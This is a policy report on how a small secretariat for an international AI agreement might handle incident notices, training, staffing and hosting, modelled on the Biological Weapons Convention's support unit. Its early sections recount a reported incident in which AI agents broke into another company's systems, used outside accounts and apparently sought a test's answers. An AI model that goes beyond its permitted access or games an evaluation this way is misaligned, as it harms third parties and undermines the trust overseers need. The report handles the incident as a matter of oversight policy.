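Over the following weeks the office would mainly have kept the record accurate. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident. Each correction should go to everyone who received the original notice, under the same reference number. If any of those services had been based abroad, the office could have made sure the government concerned knew.

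Some parties would probably have wanted a meeting. Under the same time limits as the Biological Weapons Convention, a request on 21 July would have led to a formal meeting by 19 September. Hugging Face, OpenAI and the METR team had all published detailed reports by then, so delegates would have had far more information than in 1997 or 2022. The office could have circulated the reports and arranged the meeting.

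It took specialists to find out why the agents behaved as they did. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the excerpt from METR's report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Few people outside the AI companies could interpret these transcripts, and a small secretariat is unlikely to employ any of those people.

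The investigators took no payment, but they also worked within limits that OpenAI had agreed to. They examined only how the agents behaved, and looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt lists what was out of scope, including the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage and whether the company's planned fixes would work. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. Their findings about the agents therefore deserve considerable trust, but cannot confirm that OpenAI has solved the problem. A reader commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

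METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and to have independent researchers examine the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A secretariat could help without investigating anything, by drafting standard terms in advance. These would cover which records investigators may see, what period they examine, what a company may remove from their report and when they publish it. Without such terms, each company would negotiate its own during a crisis, when it has the most to hide. The parties would have to approve the terms, and governments would have to make their companies accept them.

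### Keeping secrets

An incident notice may contain trade secrets, personal data or a description of a security flaw that nobody has fixed. Sending that description to more than a hundred governments would give some of them a way to attack affected systems. The notice should therefore have two parts. Every contact point would receive the first, with the date, the type of incident, its status and any protective advice. The second, with the technical details, would go only to people who need them to repair their systems. The office might be safer never holding those details, and could instead tell a government whom to ask.

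Domestic law may restrict what governments can send. California exempts companies' incident reports from public-records requests and tells officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports on, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Arnold and Llerena note that some American states restrict sharing further, while European law allows it with foreign governments that have signed confidentiality agreements. An AI treaty could include one such agreement for all its parties, so that they would not have to negotiate dozens of separate ones.

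Confidential papers about an accusation should be released by a set date. Only the final report of the 1997 meeting was made public, so outsiders could not judge Cuba's evidence or the American response. The papers from the 2022 meetings were public, even though the meetings were private, so anyone could see how weak the accusations were.

### False alarms and false accusations

An office that forwards every notice will forward some that are wrong. This does little harm if each notice is marked "unconfirmed" and the office sends any withdrawal to the same people. The form should not ask for a motive or a culprit on the first day. In its first statement, OpenAI said that its agents had wanted the test's answers, and METR gave a different explanation five weeks later. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police before anyone knew its source. Its chief executive later said that OpenAI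 had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Too many notices would be a worse problem. METR has documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies. If every government received an urgent message about each one, officials would soon stop reading them. Only incidents that are still under way, or that could affect another country, need an immediate alert. The rest could go into a monthly list. The sender would decide whether to send an alert or use the list, so the office would not have to judge.

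Accusations need separate treatment. In March 2022 Russia asked UNODA's Geneva branch to circulate its dossier on Ukraine, which eventually grew to more than 300 pages. A secretariat that had to forward everything immediately could end up spreading propaganda, but one that chose which accusations to forward would be taking sides. A fixed rule could avoid both problems. If a notice names another government as responsible, the secretariat would send it to that government immediately and to everyone else 48 hours later, together with any reply. The accused government could then answer before others read the accusation, but could not block it.

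### Nights and weekends

The attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend, and OpenAI's crucial alert came on a Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day. An office open 40 hours a week is closed for the other 128, so about three-quarters of incidents would begin outside office hours if they were spread evenly across the week.

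Four people cannot staff a desk around the clock, because covering the 168 hours in a week takes more than four full-time staff, even with no holidays or illness. They can share an on-call phone, each taking one week in four, and more when a colleague is away. This is tolerable if calls are rare and the person on duty only has to check a notice and forward it. Even the 24-hour limit suggested in the model clauses would require on-call cover, since a notice that arrived on Friday evening could not wait until Monday.

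A cheaper solution is to use people who are already at work. Many large organisations have a duty room or security desk at night, and its staff could follow a one-page checklist for the callback and then send the notice. National AI institutes in Asia, Europe and North America could also take turns, each covering its own daytime. Governments might hesitate to let a foreign institute see their notices first, but software could forward an encrypted message that the institute could not read. The secretariat's on-call member would then be needed only when a callback failed or a government asked for help. The channel that Washington and Beijing have announced will need similar cover, since it is evening in one capital when officials start work in the other.

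## Helping governments carry out an agreement

A warning or a reporting reminder achieves little if nobody in the government deals with it. Many governments that join an agreement have no official who knows the subject, no law that applies the agreement at home, and no money to send anyone to its meetings. The ISU spends a lot of time on these problems, and donors pay for most of that work.

### Finding somebody to write to

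In December 2016 only 110 of the Biological Weapons Convention's 178 parties had told the ISU who their national contact point was. Arms Control Law's *Non-proliferation assistance* (2016) reports that someone organising regional workshops on the unit's behalf therefore had to send every question through a country's diplomatic mission in Geneva until somebody found the right official in that country.

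By December 2022, 134 parties had a contact point, and UNODA was planning an EU-funded training course for contact points. It held the two-day course six times between May 2023 and April 2024, in cities including Addis Ababa and Bangkok. The first day covered the contact point's job and national laws, and the second covered the yearly return, with a practice exercise. According to UNODA's *Regional Training Courses for National Contact Points for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), 151 contact points benefited and 106 parties took part. By the end of the series, 152 parties had a contact point, and 18 of them had named one for the first time.

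The table shows how many parties in each region had a contact point around the time of their course.

| Region | Date | Parties | With a contact point | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, except the north | May 2023 | 43 | 32 | 74% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | October 2023 | 32 | 19 | 59% |
| Middle East and North Africa | January 2024 | 19 | 16 | 84% |
| Central Asia and the Caucasus | March 2024 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
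| Asia and the Pacific | March 2024 | 37 | 28 | 76% |
| Europe and others | April 2024 | 48 | 48 | 100% |

UNODA credits the course with the 18 new contact points. But the regional counts add up to 148, which suggests that about 14 of the 18 were in place by the month the course reached their region. A ministry that is invited has to decide whom to send, and making that decision may have mattered as much as the teaching.

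The participants described much the same difficulties everywhere. They were unsure what the job involved, other ministries answered late or not at all, some colleagues considered the data confidential, and officials often changed posts. About three-quarters of European contact points work in foreign ministries, compared with 30 per cent in the African group, where many work in defence ministries or separate agencies. UNODA advises governments to choose an office with enough authority to get answers.

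Having a contact point does not guarantee that a country will report. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, as of September 2025 Sudan and Comoros had both named one but had never reported, while the United Arab Emirates was reporting regularly without having named one.

### From a request to a result in Africa

The ISU's largest recent effort to help governments began with requests from several African parties. In 2020 the Global Partnership, a group of donors that pays for work against weapons of mass destruction, started an initiative on biological threats in Africa, and the ISU asked it for money. UNODA's *Global Partnership Support* describes the resulting project, which runs from 2022 to 2026 and aims to bring in new parties, help governments draft laws, get more of them to report, and have each one name a contact point.

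A government usually starts by sending officials to a workshop for its region of Africa. The West African workshop had 65 delegates from 14 countries. The staff draw up a work plan with each participating state, according to UNREC, the UN's disarmament centre for Africa. The government can then ask for activities at home, such as a legal drafting workshop, a review of its existing laws, a programme for members of parliament, or a course on the yearly return.

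In 2023 this help included a meeting with Ethiopian officials on coordination between ministries, a workshop in Kenya to explain to policymakers why a law was needed, and three days in Ghana improving existing drafts. Togo held a two-day course on the return. Global Partnership's *The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs continues to strengthen the universalization* notes that VERTIC, the London research group, helped with the Kenyan workshop. Bringing in outside lawyers like this lets a small unit offer expertise its own staff lack.

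Comoros is the clearest case of a country going through most of these steps. In May 2023 it had not signed the Convention. The project's staff encouraged it to join, and it did so on 14 February 2025. That July it held a national workshop that covered the yearly return. By September it had a contact point but had not yet sent a return.

It is harder to say how much of this the project caused. Chad received the same kind of encouragement but had not joined by September 2025. Three of the four countries that joined between May 2023 and that date, Tuvalu, Micronesia and Kiribati, are in the Pacific, outside the project's area. Tuvalu's delegate arrived at the Bangkok training course saying that the government had already decided to join.

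The work on laws has fewer documented results. *Supporting the Universalization and Effective Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Pettit, 2024), a UNODA briefing from about the middle of the project, lists activities in twelve countries but does not name any law passed as a result. Many governments had drafts under review. Pettit blames competing priorities, disagreement between ministries, and a shortage of comprehensive laws in the region for drafters to refer to. Some officials were also tired of reporting or confused about what help was available. A secretariat can help write a good draft in three days, but it has no influence over when a parliament debates it.

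UNODA's project page gives no budget, but a later Canadian grant to UNODA for similar work is worth C$4.5 million from March 2026 to March 2029, or about C$1.5 million a year. It funds activities in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific. Global Affairs Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC)* (2026) lists the expected results as "increased accession", "strengthened implementation" and "enhanced" capacities, but sets no number for any of them, so one new party would technically be enough to meet the first. According to UNODA, the European Union has given more than €14 million since 2006, mostly for training and similar help in developing countries.

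Most of the published evidence consists of counts of events and attendees. For the contact-point course, UNODA also collected 85 feedback forms, which were overwhelmingly positive, but people tend to rate free training favourably when they have just finished two days of it. It would be more useful to know whether each contact point still answered messages a year later, and whether the country sent a return two years in a row. Both are easy to check because the ISU already has the records.

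Results are easier to see when the help produces a document that a government has to submit. The small Implementation Support Unit for the Convention on Cluster Munitions (CCM) helps parties prepare requests for more time to meet the treaty's deadlines, according to its *CCM ISU 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Other parties can read the request and judge whether its plan is realistic. The report also calls the unit's help "more responsive, tailored and coordinated", which is much harder to check.

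### Paying for delegates to attend

Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the European Union paid for the 33 experts from developing countries who attended the August 2026 session, according to CBW Events. The sponsorship programme covers a return flight, a daily allowance and small travel expenses. UNODA's *International Cooperation and Assistance* explains that priority goes to developing countries that have never taken part or cannot regularly send experts. If money is left, the ISU can also invite states that have not joined, in the hope that they will join.

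The ISU chooses whom to sponsor in consultation with the diplomats who run the meeting. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties discuss autonomous weapons, uses a steering committee instead. The committee met in February 2023 to check the funds and choose which delegates to sponsor for the March talks, according to CCW (2023). A committee takes longer, but it protects the staff from complaints that they favoured some countries.

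Paying for one delegate's travel doesn't let a country attend two meetings at once. On the third day of the August session, the chair split the negotiation into small groups on separate subjects, and five of them were active that day. Several delegations had only one person available most of the time, and some of the smaller ones said privately that they could not follow everything. Sponsoring a second delegate would help, but holding fewer groups at once would cost less.

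### The database of offers and requests

In 2011, the parties made the ISU responsible for an assistance database. Anyone can see the offers of help in it, but only parties can see the requests, partly because a request may reveal a weakness. The ISU must report the number of offers, requests and matches each year, according to UNODA's *Assistance and Cooperation Database*.

The public list for 2026 in the BWC Implementation Support Unit's (ISU) *BWC Article X Assistance and Cooperation Database* has six offers. All are training courses, workshops or fellowships, such as a course on microbial genomics in Munich and a workshop that the ISU runs jointly with the chemical weapons organisation. None is for equipment or help with a draft law. Several delegations consider the database underused, and six offers does seem few for a treaty with 189 parties.

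One reason is that governments often post vague requests. CBW Events reported that when delegates at a meeting of experts asked how many requests the database had fulfilled, nobody could easily answer, because many were very general and others had been met only in part. A request for "laboratory capacity", for example, could mean a freezer or a ten-year programme. Some delegates suggested adding a cooperation officer to the ISU, who could presumably have asked the ministry what it needed. The fourth post, which the parties created in 2022, includes some of this work, according to CBW Events' *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (2025).

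The restriction on who sees requests also prevents universities and foundations that could help from finding out who needs it. And governments can get help without the database. An African government that wants a legal workshop can e-mail the ISU, and a donor that already works with a country has no reason to search the database for that country's requests. The database seems to serve mainly to advertise training places, which is useful but much less than the parties intended.

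The parties also ask one another to report on the cooperation they have provided, but few have done so. *BWC Article X* (2025), a study based on interviews with delegations and other experts, counts 39 reports from only twelve states and the European Union, plus the Global Partnership. The parties had asked for reports "biannually", which was unclear in English, and in August 2026 delegates had to check the other five language versions to confirm that it meant every two years.

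### Whether help is a right

The arguments about databases and workshops stem from a disagreement about what states promised in the treaty. Under Article X, parties have "the right to participate in" the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. Parties that are able to must also cooperate in developing the science further. The clause caused little controversy when states negotiated the treaty in 1971. Over the following decades, developing countries came to see it as their main benefit from joining, and by the 1990s it was one of the most bitterly contested subjects in the protocol talks.

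Many developing countries argue that rich parties owe them active support. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela go further and argue that sanctions which block medical and biological supplies violate the article. The governments they accuse reply that they already provide a lot of help and do not restrict legitimate trade. Exporting countries also want to decide for themselves whether a shipment might end up in a weapons programme. The text partly supports each side, because it creates a real duty to cooperate but doesn't specify how much help is enough or who decides. As a result, no government can show that it has complied.

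The parties are currently considering a new body to organise this help, with a steering group of up to 20 states and a trust fund. CBW Events' *International cooperation and assistance* (2025) records the arguments in August 2025 over how to finance the fund. Supporters of assessed contributions said they would make the fund predictable and give every party a stake in it. Opponents pointed out that developing countries would be paying towards their own assistance. Voluntary contributions are more flexible and have worked elsewhere, but the amount can change from year to year. Pakistan proposed "voluntary but assessed" contributions, and others worried that states would treat the suggested sums as a maximum.

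Delegates disagreed most strongly over whether a country receiving help should pay part of the cost. Donors often find that projects last longer when the recipient has invested something. But even a small charge could exclude the governments with the greatest need. Delegates disagreed less strongly over whether to refuse help to countries that are behind with their contributions.

By August 2026 the draft provided for a voluntary fund, which India described as a concession made to reach consensus. The United States then objected to accepting money from donors that are not parties to the Convention. This would exclude the European Union, which is not a party although all its members are. The Netherlands warned that it would probably not contribute separately if the EU could not. The fund's supporters had given up guaranteed money to attract donors, and now risked losing one of the main ones.

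A mixture of the two seems better than either alone. All parties could pay for basic help that any of them may need, such as training contact points and reviewing draft laws, while donors pay for larger projects. When the ISU presented cost estimates for its workshops in August 2025, it similarly argued that funding a core of activities through assessed contributions would let it plan further ahead, according to CBW Events' *WG6 discussions on national implementation and mechanism details* (2025). With mixed funding, governments could count on basic help even if the parties still disagreed about what Article X means.

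### Which kinds of help would work for AI

Contact points and training for report writers would carry over to an AI agreement with few changes. AI involves at least as many ministries as biology does, and officials will probably change jobs as often, so short online courses would work better than an occasional workshop. UNODA planned to turn its contact-point course into online modules, and its guide to implementing the Convention is available in seven languages. AI material would go out of date sooner, though, and a lesson on classifying AI incidents might need rewriting every year.

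Help with drafting laws would need a different emphasis for AI than for biosecurity. Almost every country has laboratories that handle dangerous germs, so almost every country has something for a biosecurity law to regulate. Only a few countries have companies that develop the most advanced AI models, and legal workshops in forty other countries would do very little to change how those companies train or test their models. Most governments would get more from a model law that names a responsible office, requires hospitals, banks and public bodies to report serious AI failures, and protects confidential notices from abroad.

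A secretariat should therefore measure its success by listing the countries with major developers separately and recording what each of them has in force. If it only counted the countries it had reached, it could report excellent progress while a government with three major developers still had no law requiring them to report incidents.

Governments of countries without AI developers will also need information that only foreign companies have, such as whether a model used in their hospitals has a known fault. The ISU does nothing quite like helping governments get this information. A small office could keep a list of people at each company who answer questions from governments, and arrange joint briefings so that thirty ministries don't have to ask separately. The companies would have to agree to take part, or their own governments would have to require it.

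Testing a model takes specialists, whom a small secretariat would have to borrow from national AI institutes or universities. Companies may offer free training, but they also want to sell their products and influence the rules. The secretariat should publish who paid for each course and avoid using a company's staff to advise on laws that would regulate that company. Openness would also protect the people providing help. Russia targeted this kind of cooperation in public health when it made accusations about Ukrainian laboratories in 2022. Someone may well accuse a foreign team testing AI systems in a government ministry of spying, and a published agreement would make that accusation easier to answer.

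Sponsorship will matter at least as much for AI as for biology. But a government with only two AI specialists may be unable to spare one for a week in Geneva even if a sponsor pays for the trip, so it should be able to take part online.

An assistance database for AI should start with requests specific enough for someone to fulfil. If a government asks for "two lawyers to review our draft incident law before March", a donor knows what to send, and the secretariat can check in April whether the lawyers came. A request for "help with AI governance" would attract vague goodwill, as many requests under the Biological Weapons Convention do.

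## How many people the work takes

The same few people prepare meetings, chase reports, forward notices and train officials. The ISU's size was a political compromise, so it is poor evidence of how much work a treaty creates. The staffing of other secretariats and a rough count of the ISU's own tasks are better evidence.

### Staff at founding and now

In July 2025 UN officials compared four secretariats for governments planning a secretariat for a new treaty on marine life in the high seas. Their comparison, *Matrix on the arrangements for the secretariats of selected instruments* (2025), supplies the last four rows of this table. The figures are for approved posts, some of which may be vacant.

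| Secretariat | Posts at founding | Posts now | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (ISU) | 3 (2007) | 4 (7 proposed in October 2025) | At least one more officer and an intern in December 2025 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | A few (2015) | About 3 (2025) | Host's administrative staff |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Fewer than 10 | Fewer than 10 | – |
| Minamata Convention on mercury | 12 (2018–19) | 14 (2024–25) | None beyond the 14, but 3 of them are outside the core budget |
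| Convention on Biological Diversity | 22 (1995–96) | 87 (2025–26) | 19 posts paid for by donors |
| International Seabed Authority | 20 (1996) | 57 (2025–26) | – |
| UN climate convention | 43.5 (1996) | 181 (2024–25) | Total workforce of 448 at the end of 2024 |

The cluster munitions figure is an estimate based on the CCM Implementation Support Unit's 2025 salary budget of about 364,000 Swiss francs, which would pay for roughly three people in Geneva. The seabed authority's first figure is a little misleading, because UN officials had proposed it before the authority adopted its own budget. A year later the authority had 30 posts, so it has roughly doubled since then.

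The number of parties to a treaty explains very little about the size of its secretariat. The biological weapons, biodiversity and climate treaties each have between 189 and 198 parties, but their core staffs range from 4 to 181 people.

### Why some secretariats grew

The secretariats that grew most took on work that nobody else was doing, and that work often came with a new source of money. Governments added the Kyoto Protocol and then the Paris Agreement to the climate convention, for example. Under Kyoto, the climate secretariat administered a scheme that gave projects credits for cutting emissions, and the scheme's fees went into a separate fund that paid for running it. By the end of 2024, money from outside the core budget paid for 63 per cent of the secretariat's workforce, or about 280 people.

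The seabed authority supervises governments and companies that explore the ocean floor under contract, and one of its five offices deals mainly with those contracts. The authority's professional staff grew from 6 to 34, but its support staff only from 14 to 21. The biodiversity convention gained two protocols, one on genetically modified organisms and one on sharing the benefits of genetic resources. Its secretariat now has separate divisions for science and for helping governments.

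The Minamata secretariat has hardly grown, though it has existed for only a few years. Its treaty covers only mercury, and governments get much of their help through a programme run by the UN Environment Programme and through the Global Environment Facility, a large international fund. Expanding that help would mostly require staff outside the secretariat.

The ISU's parties gave it more to do in 2011 but never a new function on the scale of supervising contracts or running a credit scheme. The consensus rule allowed Spain alone to block a larger unit that year, but the parties to the environmental treaties normally settle their budgets by consensus too. They seem to have found it easier to agree on staff once they had agreed on a job that clearly needed them.

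### The ISU's workload in a year

The ISU has 18 formal meeting days in 2026, according to the list of meetings in the United Nations report of December 2025: three five-day sessions of the working group and a three-day Meeting of States Parties. The treaty has 189 parties, and about 110 governments send a yearly report. These counts are known, but the effort per item in this table is an assumption, and readers can substitute their own estimates.

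| Task | Volume | Assumed effort | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending formal meetings | 18 days | All four staff | 72 |
| Preparing and following up meetings | 18 days | 8 person-days for each meeting day | 144 |
| Receiving, checking in and posting reports | 110 reports | Half a day each | 55 |
| Correspondence with governments | 189 parties | One day each | 189 |
| Running the office | 4 staff | 30 days each | 120 |
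| **Total** | | | **580** |

A person with 30 days' leave and 10 public holidays works about 220 days a year, so four people work 880. After their other work, 300 days are left for the databases, the sponsorship programme, the website, recruiting new parties and all the training. The ISU held 55 training events between 2022 and August 2025, about 15 a year. If each took 15 person-days to plan, hold and report to a donor, training would use 225 of the 300 days.

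On these assumptions, four people are fully occupied but not overwhelmed. The result depends heavily on how long correspondence takes. If each government took two days a year instead of one, only 111 days would remain, and the secretariat would have to cut half the training. Under the original assumptions, losing the fourth post would reduce the staff by a quarter but the time for work beyond the routine by more than half, to 128 days.

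Analysing the yearly reports would add only 165 person-days, or three-quarters of one post, if each report took two days instead of half a day. The cluster munitions unit already does some of this analysis. It received 61 of the 103 annual reports due in one recent cycle and used them to look for gaps and decide which governments needed help. In 2025 it also helped with five governments' requests for longer deadlines to clear contaminated land. This account comes from the unit itself, but the amount of work is plausible for about three people, because they had only six days of large meetings that year, plus five coordinating committee meetings.

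The workload peaks in a few weeks of the year, which yearly totals don't show. Eight of the ISU's 18 meeting days in 2026 fall between 7 and 16 December. During the February session, the chair also held consultations from eight to ten in the evening, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). When the August session split into small groups, delegates led them, since four people could not have taken notes in five rooms at once. An office that needs extra staff for three weeks a year should borrow them for those weeks, because permanent staff hired for the peak would have too little to do in the spring.

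### People who are not in the budget

When the Meeting of States Parties opened in December 2025, assessed contributions paid for four ISU posts. The meeting's report lists five officers from the unit and an intern, so donors presumably paid for the fifth officer. Three ISU officers and a documents assistant staffed an earlier meeting in the 2022 preparations, according to a United Nations record.

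CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) describes how an ISU intern edited the negotiating text live on screen during the working group's session that month, including putting square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed, around amendments to other amendments. Richard Guthrie, who wrote the account, called the intern the "unsung hero of the week" and thought the talks would have gone more slowly without the intern's work. Relying on an intern for this is a little alarming for a treaty on weapons of mass destruction, because interns leave after a few months and somebody has to train their replacements.

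The host organisation's staff do even more of the work. UN Geneva's finance service compiles the accounts showing which governments have paid, as UNODA's *Latest Information* page shows. Other UN staff provide the meeting rooms, interpreters and sound, so meetings depend on their working hours. In December 2023, an argument over the working group's report ran past six in the evening, and the meeting had to move to a smaller room without interpretation, BWPP reported.

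The cluster munitions unit valued the support it received in 2025 from its host, the demining centre in Geneva, at about 138,000 francs, or about a third of what the unit spent on its own staff. The support covered finance, recruitment, computing, offices and other services. A stand-alone office has to employ its own support staff. The seabed authority, which is independent of the UN, began with 14 support staff and six professionals, whereas the ISU's first three posts were all professional (BWC Implementation Support Unit 2007).

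Donor-funded staff are harder to count on. The biodiversity secretariat would lose 19 of its 106 posts if its donors stopped paying, and the climate secretariat would lose most of its workforce. Very small offices are vulnerable even when their funding is secure. In 2025 the cluster munitions unit dealt with a staff changeover, a recruitment and sick leave. When one person is away from a unit of three, it loses a third of its staff and possibly the only person who knows how the reporting system works.

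Long-serving staff are valuable partly because diplomats move on. Before the 2022 Review Conference, various people and organisations worked to teach delegates how scientific advice works. By February 2026, perhaps only a handful of those delegates were still attending, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The Working Group had also changed its chair and one of its vice-chairs by then, but Daniel Feakes had been the ISU's chief throughout. A permanent official can tell a new delegate who asks what the parties tried five years ago and why it failed.

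### The proposal for seven posts

The ISU's fourth post is temporary. The parties created it in 2022 for 2023 to 2027, so if they renew the unit without mentioning the post, the staff will fall to three. The United Nations draft of October 2025 would have made the post permanent and added three more, for a total of seven.

The drafters justified the new posts by the additional work. The ISU would support two bodies, one to organise help for governments and one to review science. It would also run a training programme on the yearly reports, build and maintain several databases, and service a new working group on compliance and verification. The draft does not divide the three posts among these tasks.

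Three extra people would probably not be too many. The proposed working group would meet for up to 20 days a year, compared with 15 for the present one, and the steering group on assistance would meet for four. With the Meeting of States Parties, that makes up to 27 formal days instead of 18, not counting any for science. At 12 person-days for each meeting day, as in the table, the nine extra days would take half a post. The staff would also have to advise governments on designing projects, check that no other donor was paying for them, and monitor the results.

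Delegates could not agree on the number of staff in December 2025 because they had not decided which tasks the unit would receive. CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025) adds that many delegations were already struggling to persuade their governments to accept higher contributions. In February 2026 they agreed on the paragraph about expanding the unit but left the numbers of additional and total staff in square brackets. One delegate first wanted to know how many people each of the two new bodies would get. The United States had "will" changed to "should" in the description of what the unit would consist of, because only a Review Conference can decide that.

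So a larger unit is still under discussion, but the working group has not yet agreed to the three extra posts. The CBW Events reports on the August 2026 session record no agreement on a number, and the ISU circulated another revision of the draft after that session. As of 5 December 2026, the group's final session and the year's Meeting of States Parties have not yet taken place. Even if the group agrees on seven posts, its report will be a recommendation, and the Review Conference due in 2027 could reopen the question. The UN would then have to advertise the posts and select people, so the new staff would probably not start before 2028.

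### Borrowing scientists

Seven people could not follow all the biology that matters to the Convention. Under the science and technology review mechanism in the draft, outside experts would do the scientific work and the ISU would support them.

The mechanism would have a large Review Group, open to experts from all the parties, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts. Governments would nominate candidates for the committee. The mechanism's chair would then consult them and propose a list for the Review Conference to adopt as a whole. Temporary working groups could study particular subjects, normally at 60 days' notice, or less if their members agree. The Review Group would report to the parties every year and give each Review Conference a compilation of five years' reports.

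Several parts of this are still in dispute. Delegates disagreed in February over whether the yearly Meeting of States Parties could create a temporary working group or whether that had to wait for a Review Conference. Some wanted the experts to report by consensus, although many of those delegates would accept a report that set out the different views. That concession is important because scientists who must agree on every sentence may leave out whatever is most uncertain, which is often what governments need to hear about.

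The parties also have simpler ways to borrow people. Under the October draft, governments could nominate and pay for experts to help other governments complete their yearly reports, and the ISU would maintain the network. A planned database of help for victims of an attack would list individual experts as well as mobile laboratories. Rosters like these are cheap, but a listed expert may have changed jobs or be unable to travel that month. The office therefore has to check availability regularly, just as it has to test its contact points' telephone numbers.

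Another method is secondment, in which an employer lends a member of staff and usually keeps paying their salary. The biodiversity secretariat started with a similar arrangement, in which other UN bodies paid for four of its first 22 posts. The environment programme paid for two, and the agencies for agriculture and for education and science paid for one each. Secondment can give a new office experienced people quickly, but it can also bias the office towards whoever can afford to lend them. In the 1990s rich countries lent the UN's peacekeeping department so many officers free of charge that developing countries objected, and the General Assembly restricted the practice in 1997.

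The office needs some knowledge of the subject whichever of these methods it uses. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, says that in his experience the wording of a question strongly affects the answer, and the experts may know something important that officials never thought to ask about. He argues that officials often imagine science advice as just asking a question and getting an answer. At least one staff member therefore has to understand the subject well enough to discuss the question with the experts before they begin. That person does not need to be a leading scientist, but a diplomat with no technical background would find this hard.

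### Conflicts of interest

Delegates agreed long ago that the experts in the science mechanism should act as individuals rather than represent their governments. Making sure they do is much harder, because governments will nominate them and often employ them.

Funding is part of the problem. In August 2025 delegates asked whether experts would lose some independence if assessed contributions did not cover their travel, according to CBW Events (2025). In February 2026 they agreed that assessed contributions would pay for the members of the Reporting Committee, while the temporary groups could use both assessed and voluntary contributions. Canada accepted one paragraph on the experts only provisionally. It wanted to see whether they would be independent, because the parties do not normally pay for governments' own representatives to attend meetings.

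The experts would also have to declare conflicts of interest. In August 2026 delegates asked what would happen to someone who failed to declare one, and whether the government that nominated them would be at fault. They did not settle either question. Some worried that the requirement would be ineffective without a penalty. Guthrie thinks they underrate the damage to the expert's reputation, since the person could lose future appointments and research money. He is probably right about academics who depend on public committees and grants. The threat would be weaker for someone who planned to return to a well-paid job in industry.

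### Technical staff for an AI agreement

An AI agreement with few members would not create much routine work. Suppose it has 30 parties that each send one report a year, and it holds 10 days of formal meetings a year. With two staff and the assumptions in the ISU's table, the routine work would take 205 of the 440 available person-days. Two people could manage that, but they could not share an on-call telephone for long, so the size of the office may depend more on the need for night and weekend cover than on the amount of paperwork.

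Technical work would require more staff. If developers released 20 covered models a year, and two specialists each spent 15 days reviewing each model's evaluations, the reviews would take 600 person-days a year. That is nearly three full-time posts, and almost three times the routine work. The load would also be uneven, because companies tend to respond to one another's releases.

A small secretariat would struggle to hire those specialists. The leading companies can pay an experienced researcher several times what an international organisation offers, and a researcher who leaves the field for four years may find much of their knowledge out of date. It would make more sense to hire one or two technically trained people who can frame a question, find the right reviewers and explain their answer to diplomats. People on loan for weeks or months from national AI institutes, universities and independent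 evaluators would then do most of the reviewing, though this would leave the institutes with fewer staff to test their own countries' models.

The pool of reviewers is also less independent than in biology. Few people outside the largest AI companies have trained or closely examined the most capable models. Many people with that experience work for a developer, used to work for one, or own shares in one. Others depend on a company for research grants, free computing or early access to its models, and may lose that access if they publish an awkward finding. If the secretariat excluded everyone with such ties, it would be left with reviewers who had rarely worked with the systems they were judging.

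A better rule would exclude people from particular cases. Each reviewer would declare any shares, grants, free computing, offers of future work and jobs held over the past few years, and the secretariat would publish the declaration. Nobody could review a model from a company they had such a tie to, or from its close competitors. Current employees of developers could explain technical points to a panel but would not write its conclusions. A reviewer who hid a tie would leave the roster for a fixed period, and somebody else would redo the review. The nominating government would be at fault only if it had known about the tie. These penalties are modest, but they would settle the question that the biological weapons delegates left open.

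Seconded officials need a slightly different rule, because they are likely to be loyal to their government. An official on loan from a national institute should take instructions only from the head of the secretariat and should not handle reports or incidents from their own country. No country should supply more than one seconded official at a time. In an office of four, that would still let two countries provide half the staff, so assessed contributions should pay for at least the head and the person who chooses the reviewers.

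The roster has to exist before anyone needs it. Sixty days' notice may be tolerable for a study of new laboratory methods, but it is too long to wait for the members of an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face break-in. If the parties approved a list of reviewers each year, with their declarations already on file, the staff would only have to find out who is free and who has a conflict of interest in the case at hand. With 60 names on the list, they could probably do that in a day.

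## Choosing a host and paying for the work

Even a two-person secretariat needs an employer, a bank account, somewhere to work, and a country that will admit every delegation to its meetings. An agreement has none of these unless its members create a new organisation, so small secretariats usually rely on a host organisation for them. The host's rules then affect how the secretariat hires people, how it spends money, and whether it can keep operating when members pay late.

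### Four ways to host a secretariat

In July 2025, UN officials compared secretariats for the high seas treaty and described three models. The seabed authority is an independent organisation. The climate secretariat has a formal link to the UN, but no UN department runs it. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) provides the secretariats for the biodiversity and mercury treaties. The Convention on Cluster Munitions follows a fourth model, in which its unit works inside a demining centre that is not part of the UN. The first three rows of this table are based on the UN comparison.

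| Host | Legal status | Who appoints the head | Administration | Setting up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seabed authority) | Its own international legal personality | Member states elect the head for four years | Its own staff, and an auditor its members choose | Members approved the agreement with Jamaica, the host country, at their fifth session |
| Linked to the UN (climate) | Can sign contracts, own property and go to court in Germany; no express international status | UN Secretary-General, after consulting the parties | Its own staff, under UN audit | Parties chose Bonn at their first conference and approved the agreement with Germany at their second |
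| UN body (mercury) | Relies on the UN's | Head of UNEP, after consulting the parties | UNEP, plus services bought from a neighbouring secretariat | No new agreement with Switzerland |
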